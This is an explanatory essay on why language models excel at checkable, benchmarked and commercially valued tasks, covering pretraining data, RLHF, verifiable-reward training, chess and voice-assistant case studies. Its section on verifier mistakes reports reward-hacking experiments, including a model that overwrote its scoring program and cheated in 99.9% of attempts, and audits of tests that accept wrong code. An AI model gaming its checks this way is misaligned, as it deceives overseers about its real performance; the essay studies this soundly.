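# Why AI models are strongest where developers aim training: automatic checking, benchmarks and commercial demand

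## Uneven abilities and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. The abilities of such models are uneven, and the pattern does not follow what people find hard. GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026, is a good example. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives it a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these problems can take experts weeks. (Epoch AI is the research organisation that runs the test.)

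The same model does much worse with everyday scenes. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models and a group of twenty people 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked sedans or why someone stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6% correctly at its highest reasoning setting. With tools for re-examining the picture, it reached 59.3% on a subset of 388 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now scores slightly higher on Scale Labs' leaderboard, at 55.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which every reviewer agreed, but that probably does not explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

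On simpler questions, models struggle more with consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, contains 544 elementary prompts. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. The best of them scored 92.4% on this stricter test. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam targets known weak spots and is not a fair sample of easy questions.

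A model's *capability profile* is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Profiles can be very uneven even within paid work. On the Scale Labs leaderboards, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming tasks in open-source projects, but 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of remote freelance-style jobs. Profiles also differ between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

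A language model may be strong at some tasks and weak at others because of what its developers chose to train it for, or because some tasks are inherently harder for this kind of model. If developers' choices explain the pattern, directing data, scoring and money at other tasks would have produced different strengths, whereas if difficulty explains it, some tasks would remain hard whatever developers chose. Outsiders have trouble separating the two explanations because developers have good reason to choose tasks on which they expect training to work.

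### Where choices enter training

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a collection of text from the tokens before it. The higher the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the better its score. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to mark the predictions. The developer influences what the model learns by choosing the text, including how much code, how many textbooks and which languages to include. The resulting model is called a *base model*.

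A toy experiment shows the effect of that choice. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million worked solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a grid. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, including boards that were not in its training data. But it failed on a board one move from the solution, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. It failed because random scrambling almost never produces an easy board (only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution), so the training set contained practically none. A choice of data can therefore leave a gap that nobody intended. This model was trained only on puzzle solutions, though, while a commercial model is trained on an enormous variety of text, so the experiment demonstrates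 one way a gap can arise but not how the gaps in GPT-6 Astra arose.

The puzzle model showed no *transfer*, which is improvement on kinds of tasks a model was not trained on. It would have shown transfer if practice on scrambled boards had also taught it to finish nearly solved ones.

*Post-training* covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which people write good answers to a list of prompts and the model learns to produce similar ones. The developer picks the prompts, and the writers decide what a good answer looks like, normally under the developer's instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such answers are expensive to collect. There is also no single right answer to copy for qualities such as politeness or creativity. People often find it much easier to compare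 two answers than to write an ideal one.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) builds on that fact. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. Liu and colleagues take an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that. From many such choices the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. For example, it should score the Ramaphosa answer above the Zuma one. The usual method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

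P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A leads by one point, it has about a 73% chance of winning, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training sets the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, a reward model can rank answers, but no particular score means "correct".

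The last step of RLHF trains the language model to give answers that score highly. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the model produced by imitation training, because it might otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and get high scores for answers that are no better. The developer chooses the prompts and recruits the annotators, but the annotators' preferences determine the scores.

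*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, an automatic procedure that determines whether an answer is right. For example, a verifier can be a suite of software tests that code either passes or fails. The model tries many answers to each problem, and training shifts it towards those that the verifier accepts. The reward doesn't depend on an annotator's taste, but someone at the developer or a supplier still decides which problems to include and what counts as passing.

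Verifiers vary in quality, and mathematics has an unusually good one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls problems that can be checked this way the best case. A famous conjecture is already an exact specification that mathematicians have examined for decades, and Lean's designers built the language specifically to keep out false proofs. Most jobs don't come with an exact specification, so somebody has to write one, which can take more work than the job itself. In processor design, by Kruer's anecdotal count, a typical project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer.

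FrontierMath uses a simpler check, which compares the model's final answer with the known solution. The answer must be of a stated type, such as a number. Answer keys contain mistakes too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June the organisation corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more.

To train a model for longer jobs, a developer needs a *reinforcement-learning environment*, a simulated workplace or problem set where the model practises, with tasks, tools and a scoring rule. One might contain a mock customer database, an email account and a script that checks at the end whether the right customer got the refund. Developers choose environments according to what they want the model to become good at. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", and mentions documents, spreadsheets and presentations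 among the results.

### Checkable, measured and paid for

People arguing about uneven ability often conflate three properties of a task: whether a machine can check the result, whether a public test measures the task, and whether anyone pays for it.

A *checkable task* is one whose results a verifier can score quickly, reliably and with little effort. Tasks are checkable to different degrees, and one that is easy to check may still be hard to create. Answers about the everyday scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* were easy to grade once Guo and colleagues had written a reference answer and a *rubric* (a list of criteria that an answer must meet), even though the scenes seem to call for judgement. They used a language model as judge, and judges from three different companies agreed on more than 95% of the answers. Making the questions took much more work, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts survived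 review. The coffee mug question is even easier to check, since the answer is 4 and any computer can compare two numbers, but somebody first has to find the picture and count the mugs. A developer who wants to train on such tasks therefore needs a large supply of questions as well as an easy way to check the answers.

Outsiders can compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as FrontierMath. A model's score depends partly on the test conditions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Scores can also become unreliable through *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn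 known software flaws into working attacks. Descriptions of old flaws may well have been in the training data, so the company built a second version using flaws from the previous three months.

Developers sometimes support the benchmarks used to test their models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* lists OpenAI as a supporter of the project. Such support does not make the scores wrong, but it suggests that a company can influence which abilities get public scores as well as which ones get training.

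Tests can check code automatically, a dozen well-known benchmarks cover it, and companies buy it in quantity. Because code has all three properties, its rapid progress is compatible with almost any explanation of how developers choose what to train for, and doesn't help decide between them. Tasks with only one or two of these properties are more informative.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 require a model to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. They are much discussed and their solutions can be checked, but no customer needs the puzzles solved.

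Companies pay well for advice on executive decisions, but good advice is hard to recognise automatically. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark of 413 questions about such decisions, and human experts spent more than 4,000 hours on its evaluation. It also tested a language model as a grader. On one measure, the share of a checklist that an answer fulfilled, the language model's scores were close to the human graders' for one model (61.0% against 61.9%) but well below them for another (51.1% against 58.4%). *EuroExec* concludes that no automatic measure yet equals human grading. Tax work is partly easier to check, since parts of a return have a right answer. But *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, also requires the model to notice issues that the client overlooked, and it grades the result against a rubric.

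Some paid work has a fairly clear check but no public benchmark. For instance, OpenAI reports scores on internal database-migration tasks. Businesses need migrations done, and one can check the result by comparing the old records with the new, but outsiders cannot run OpenAI's test.

The properties also influence each other. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa, Holter and Patel released a benchmark and chose its subjects according to where they expect frontier models to matter most. It includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). If benchmark builders choose subjects for their commercial value, a model may improve on their benchmarks because its developers are pursuing higher scores, revenue, or both.

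### The competing explanations

There are five current explanations for language models' uneven abilities. Some of them are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about how much each one explains.

The best-known explanation is that checkable tasks improve fastest because developers can use a verifier to run reinforcement learning on them at scale. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a version of this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that what matters is whether a result can be verified, not whether the task can be specified. A broader explanation is that models improve at whatever developers decide to train, checkable or not, and that developers make these decisions based on revenue. A third is that developers train towards popular benchmarks, so scores rise faster than the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure.

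Two other explanations give selection a smaller role. One is that general ability rises across tasks as models improve, and the peaks and dips are variations around a common trend. The other is that some tasks are inherently harder, perhaps because they depend on information that text rarely contains or because they take a long time. Researchers measure this with a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

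## The view that checkable tasks improve fastest

Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute or two. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei based a prediction on this difference. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

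Wei counts a task as verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution ("low noise").
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

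One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, meets all five conditions. A program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement, and a smaller outer hexagon is better. Most benchmarks fail the last condition because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy similarly argued that a model can practise a task if the task is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Wei's list has no equivalent of the resettable condition. A script can reset a simulated refund desk by restoring the customer database after every attempt, but a negotiation with a real supplier can't be reset, even if its outcome is easy to score. A month later Karpathy (2025) described RLVR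 as the major new stage that developers had added to training that year.

Wei's main evidence for the law is weak. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify no matter what drives progress. The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a checkable task AI has failed at was not solvable yet. Better evidence comes from how RLVR works and what it has produced.

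### How a verifier changes a model

RLVR borrows its objective from RLHF. Liu and colleagues write it in roughly this form:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − τ · D(π, π_ref)

Here x is a problem from the training set, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is the reward. D measures how far the model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, and τ sets the size of the penalty for moving. In RLVR the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is the share of attempts that pass.

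The objective leaves open how to change the model. One widely used method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem and the verifier scores each one. Every answer then gets an "advantage", which is the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

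A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It caps the benefit from changing any one answer's probability, which keeps each update small. Earlier methods needed a second model to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of computing power.

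Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success affects training more than a common one.

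If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight will contain no right answer 92% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is 99.9%.

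So a verifier alone is not enough. The model must already succeed now and then, which depends on its pretraining and on whether the developer can find problems of suitable difficulty. (Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities or only strengthens ones the model already has.)

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

RLVR became widely known in January 2025 through the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek took the unusual step of skipping imitation training and applying RLVR directly to a base model, using problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Half the reward was for a correct result, checked against an answer key or with software tests. The other half was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. DeepSeek gave no reward for the quality of the reasoning.

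At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. The model's reasoning also became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Current models score far higher, but few later experiments isolate the effect of a verifier so clearly.

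R1-Zero's abilities were uneven, much as Wei's law would predict. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it had limited ability to write or answer open-ended questions. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of another model.

DeepSeek then built the full R1 model with additional stages of imitation and reinforcement learning. In the last stage it also used reward models for requests that no verifier could check. The AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in that stage, while the mathematics score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Models can evidently improve quickly without a verifier. But DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training risked *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing the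 task better. R1-Zero had trained against its rule-based checks for 10,400 steps. Checkable tasks may therefore improve fastest partly because training on them can usefully continue for longer.

R1 was also weak in one checkable area, repairing large programs. Software tests can check these repairs, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such work, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model. That fits Wei's condition about speed. The obstacle seems to have been temporary, since leading models now reach near-perfect scores on some long programming tasks.

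DeepSeek gave the verifier only part of the credit. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The company said this kind of training requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest current case for the view is in mathematics, where Lean can check every step of a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released it on November 20, 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read closely, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

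The certification covered four points. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks of all 175,187 modules, with no rejections. Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. One independently written checker got through the whole proof in about 28 minutes, while mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

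In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. Only a few years earlier, djbinder recalls, people mocked the best models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably.

In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% solve a problem in full and another 27% solve special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% come with complete Lean proofs.

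Wei's law predicts such fast progress in the field with the best verifier. But OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model produced results on roughly 9%. A problem that is easy to check can evidently still be hard to solve, even for a model that is very good at mathematics.

Most of OpenAI's successes were general arguments, and only 21% of its results were counterexamples. This suggests that AI did not succeed mainly by generating candidates until one passed, which is the simplest way to exploit a checker. That method works best for counterexamples, where a single object can disprove a general claim, while general arguments are much harder to find by guessing.

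Computer checking also makes progress easier to see. Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because programs could check it. An equally large advance in historical research or management could take years to establish. Some of the apparent gap between mathematics and other fields may therefore come from how quickly people can recognise good work.

### Training with a verifier and searching with one

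A developer can use a verifier while training a model or while searching for the answer to a particular problem. Training on the verifier's results changes the model, which can then work on new problems without a verifier. A search leaves the model unchanged and uses the verifier to select the attempts that work.

Google's AlphaEvolve is an example of search. Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check that keeps improving solutions to one problem, such as packing hexagons. Fitting a system so closely to a single problem does no harm when that problem is valuable and unsolved, though it would be a fault in ordinary machine learning, where the aim is to do well on new problems.

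Searching over many attempts can make a mediocre model look impressive. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the checker is perfect, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success 99.3% of the time. Where nobody can check the attempts, the model still fails 99% of the time. Solving hard problems with a checker is therefore weaker evidence of the model's own ability than it may seem.

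Search does not seem to explain OpenAI's results, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that finding an earlier set of ten solutions took tokens that would cost about $2,000 in total at the rates for its Sol model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean only afterwards. For the 372 results in October, Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. They put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which rules out a search by thousands of agents.

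At least in the set of ten, the model found the arguments before it wrote any formal proof of them, so much of the skill must lie in the model itself. The mathematical results fit two explanations: that skill could have come from reinforcement learning against verifiers or from a general improvement in reasoning.

### Tasks that are harder to check than to do

Checking is not always easier than solving, as Wei acknowledges. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking somebody else's sum. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

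How hard an answer is to check often depends on what the solver provides. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but it is hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the solver also supplies the factors. Lean works similarly, since the solver has to provide every step of the argument and the computer only has to check each one.

Some tasks have no such supporting evidence. A programmer who claims that software has a security flaw can demonstrate the attack. Someone who claims that it has no flaws is making a claim about every possible attack, which a list of failed attacks doesn't prove. Much professional work involves claims of this second kind, such as that a contract has no loopholes or that a plan overlooks nothing important. A verifier can reward a model for each problem it finds, but rewarding the model for correctly reporting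 that there are none is much harder.

Wei answers that people can often make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key lets a program mark a competition problem instantly, and a thorough set of tests lets people check a program without reading it line by line. This answer is persuasive, but it changes the view somewhat. If preparation can make a task checkable, then checkability depends partly on where people spend money and effort, and using it to explain why models are good at a task means taking those choices into account.

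### When verifiers make mistakes

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects.

Even a low rate of false positives can matter on hard problems, because wrong answers make up a larger share of what the verifier rewards when the model is rarely right. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 2% are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. It then rewards 200 right answers and 196 wrong ones. Once the model gets half its answers right, the same verifier rewards 5,000 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

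The damage may still be small. Under this verifier a right answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer earns 0.02 on average. Training therefore still pushes strongly towards right answers. Gupta and Joshi express this difference as

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which is 0.98 in the example. If mistakes fall at random, J determines how strongly training pushes in the right direction. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mostly slows training as long as J is above zero, while at zero or below, extra computing power cannot help. At the same value of J, false positives tend to do more harm than false negatives.

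Some models tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their training rewards. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. The performance of a model from another family collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions.

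Verifier errors are much more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. In another experiment, the researchers built a verifier for arithmetic problems that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier. In a third experiment, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers that only opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". When a small model could overwrite the program that scored it, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

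These are all cases of reward hacking, and they show a gap in Wei's list. "Low noise" refers to how closely the check matches real quality, but the kind of error matters more than the amount. A verifier that is right nearly all the time before training can still be useless if it has one flaw that the model can find and repeat.

Real test suites have many flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker, with repeated attempts, found wrong repairs that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a single attempt per task got wrong repairs past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks from the newer SWE-bench Pro V2. The figure for Terminal-Bench 4.1 was 2 of 62, so better tests are possible. These rates come from deliberate attacks and show how many tasks have a gap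 in their tests, but a model that is trying to solve the problem may never produce a wrong solution that passes.

Honest attempts can also pass a check when they are wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes fixes that passed all the developers' tests but were still wrong, in some cases because the problem description was too vague.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such ordinary gaps affect training by training a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks in two ways. One version earned rewards by passing the original tests, of which there were about three per task. The other had to pass a separate set of about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Nearly half of the programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests contained real bugs, and the rest failed for other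 reasons. But on new tasks, the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other.

Zhang also found that the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and that the model was already writing the same faulty programs before training began. It had apparently not learned to exploit the tests. The result is reassuring about accidental gaps in tests, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find gaps that this one missed.

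Tests also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two AI models to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training. Where a test looked too strict, an agent wrote an alternative repair that followed the instructions and ran the tests on it. The audit found that the tests rejected a correct repair on 1,091 tasks, or 48%. To pass such a test, a model may have to guess a detail missing from the instructions. Answer checkers in mathematics have a milder version of this problem, since a simple one may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct.

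The kind of error a checker makes helps explain why progress might slow outside mathematics and code. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checking the same problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Developers training models on medicine or open-ended writing usually have to use a language model as judge, often with a rubric, so their checker tends to be too lenient rather than too strict. Gupta and Joshi add that this leniency is dangerous only if the model being trained can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes.

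Lean removes most of these problems, but it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. The Lean community took two of its four steps on the Riemann hypothesis to rule out this kind of error. It could do so quickly because the statement was short, famous and already in the library.

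Researchers know much less about long jobs in which a model uses several tools and a script checks the result at the end. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of such scripts but no studies of how the scripts' errors affect training. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems.

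## The view that abilities follow developers' choices and revenue

According to a second view, models become good at whichever trainable tasks companies choose to train them on, and companies choose mostly by revenue. Checkability cannot be the whole explanation, because far more tasks are checkable than any developer trains on. A program can mark a crossword or a bus timetable as easily as a sum, but a developer still has to decide to train a model on it.

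Karpathy moved towards this view in 2026. In a talk that April, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he still held that models peak in areas such as mathematics and code because developers can reward correct answers there. But he added that developers have probably left out many checkable tasks because few customers need them. He described the pattern as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". In a post after the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and market size determine what the leading companies put into their reinforcement-learning data, but that he was still not entirely satisfied with the explanation.

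Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, also published a version in the form of an equation:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

He had an AI model write that summary, and the equation does not appear in the talk. None of its terms has a unit, so it is only a rough guide. Taken literally, it implies that a task with no economic value can't become a strength, which seems too strong. Economic value also presumably works by attracting attention and paying for data, in which case the equation counts it twice.

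This view combines the claim that developers' training choices determine what models are good at with the claim that revenue determines those choices. Either claim could be true without the other.

Both are hard to test, because companies publish little about their training data. If the only evidence that a company cared about a skill is that its model has it, the view can explain any result and predicts nothing. Useful evidence has to show the company's effort independently of the model's ability.

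### Chess

Chess meets all five of Wei's conditions. A computer can instantly check whether a move is legal, chess engines evaluate positions better than any person, and a developer can run thousands of games at the same time. But few customers would pay for a language model to play chess. If being easy to check were enough to make models good at a task, they should play chess very well.

Karpathy used chess in the talk to show how much a model's abilities depend on its developer. He said that OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that many people took this for general progress. He attributed the improvement to a huge amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to the pretraining text. He was recalling something he had read online, and the public record supports only part of his account.

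GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, according to the appendix of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper that used chess puzzles as one of its tests of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. The games were written out as lists of moves, and OpenAI included only those between players with an Elo rating of at least 1800.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, using the same kind of curve as the reward models described earlier:

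expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. A player rated 1800 is a strong club player. Games collected indiscriminately from the web would include many by weaker players, so somebody at OpenAI must have filtered them.

The appendix does not state how many games there were or whether GPT-3.5 was trained on fewer. Measuring the games' effect would require comparing GPT-4 with an otherwise identical model trained without them, which OpenAI did not do. The paper also found that larger models solved more puzzles even before any training on puzzles, so scale seems to have helped too.

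The jump in playing strength is less clear than Karpathy's account suggests. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) estimated its rating at about 1800, after it beat a chess engine set to about 1700 and lost respectably to one set to about 2000. Slatton had earlier hoped to get GPT-4 to about 1000, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. Carlini, a casual player, also found that GPT-4 could not get through a game without illegal moves, while the new model could win. *Debunking the Chessboard* put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750 over hundreds of games, 16% of which included illegal moves.

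OpenAI released the strong player, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, six months after GPT-4, despite its lower version number. It had probably seen a similar collection of games. Prompting also mattered. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows language models closely, describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who suspected that presenting a game as a conversation makes a model play much worse. With better prompts, including three examples of valid moves, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o apparently already had much of the skill but did not show it in the chat format.

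Language models then stayed weak at chess for years while they improved quickly at mathematics and programming. The best model tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, had a rating of about 758. The type of network does not seem to be the obstacle, because a transformer (the design behind language models) with only 270 million parameters reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games after training on 10 million games annotated by a chess engine.

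Some recent models play chess better. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rating of 1869 on one leaderboard in April 2026, though ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large gain in chess from the Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3. That gain could come from chess training or from better general reasoning.

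Chess is therefore good evidence that checkability isn't enough, and fairly good evidence that a developer's choice of data matters. It fits poorly with the claim about revenue, because OpenAI selected chess games for training despite having little prospect of earning money from them. Companies must sometimes train for other reasons.

### A voice assistant and a coding agent

Karpathy's other main example compares two OpenAI products in April 2026. The free Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT fumbled very simple questions, while the best paid version of Codex, the company's coding agent, could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. In the post, quoted in Willison (2026), Karpathy added a commercial reason to the usual one about automatic checking. He said that code is worth more to business customers, so most of the team works on improving it.

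The products differed in other ways. Willison points out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model from the GPT-4o era, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Codex users had far newer models, such as GPT-5.4. A voice assistant also has to answer almost immediately, while a coding agent can reason at length, run its code and correct its mistakes. OpenAI has to keep the cost of each free conversation low, whereas its heaviest Codex users were paying $200 a month.

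A fairer test would compare the same model's answers to the same everyday questions by voice and by text. Newer models would probably have done better than voice mode, but its age does not explain everything, since even GPT-6 Astra answers only about half the questions about everyday scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new voice model passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 and keeps talking while it waits for the answer. The new model did much better than its predecessor on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and on BrowseComp, which tests web research. OpenAI already had much of the missing ability elsewhere but had not connected it to the voice product. The episode is therefore much better evidence of where OpenAI put its effort than of how effort changes a single model's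 abilities.

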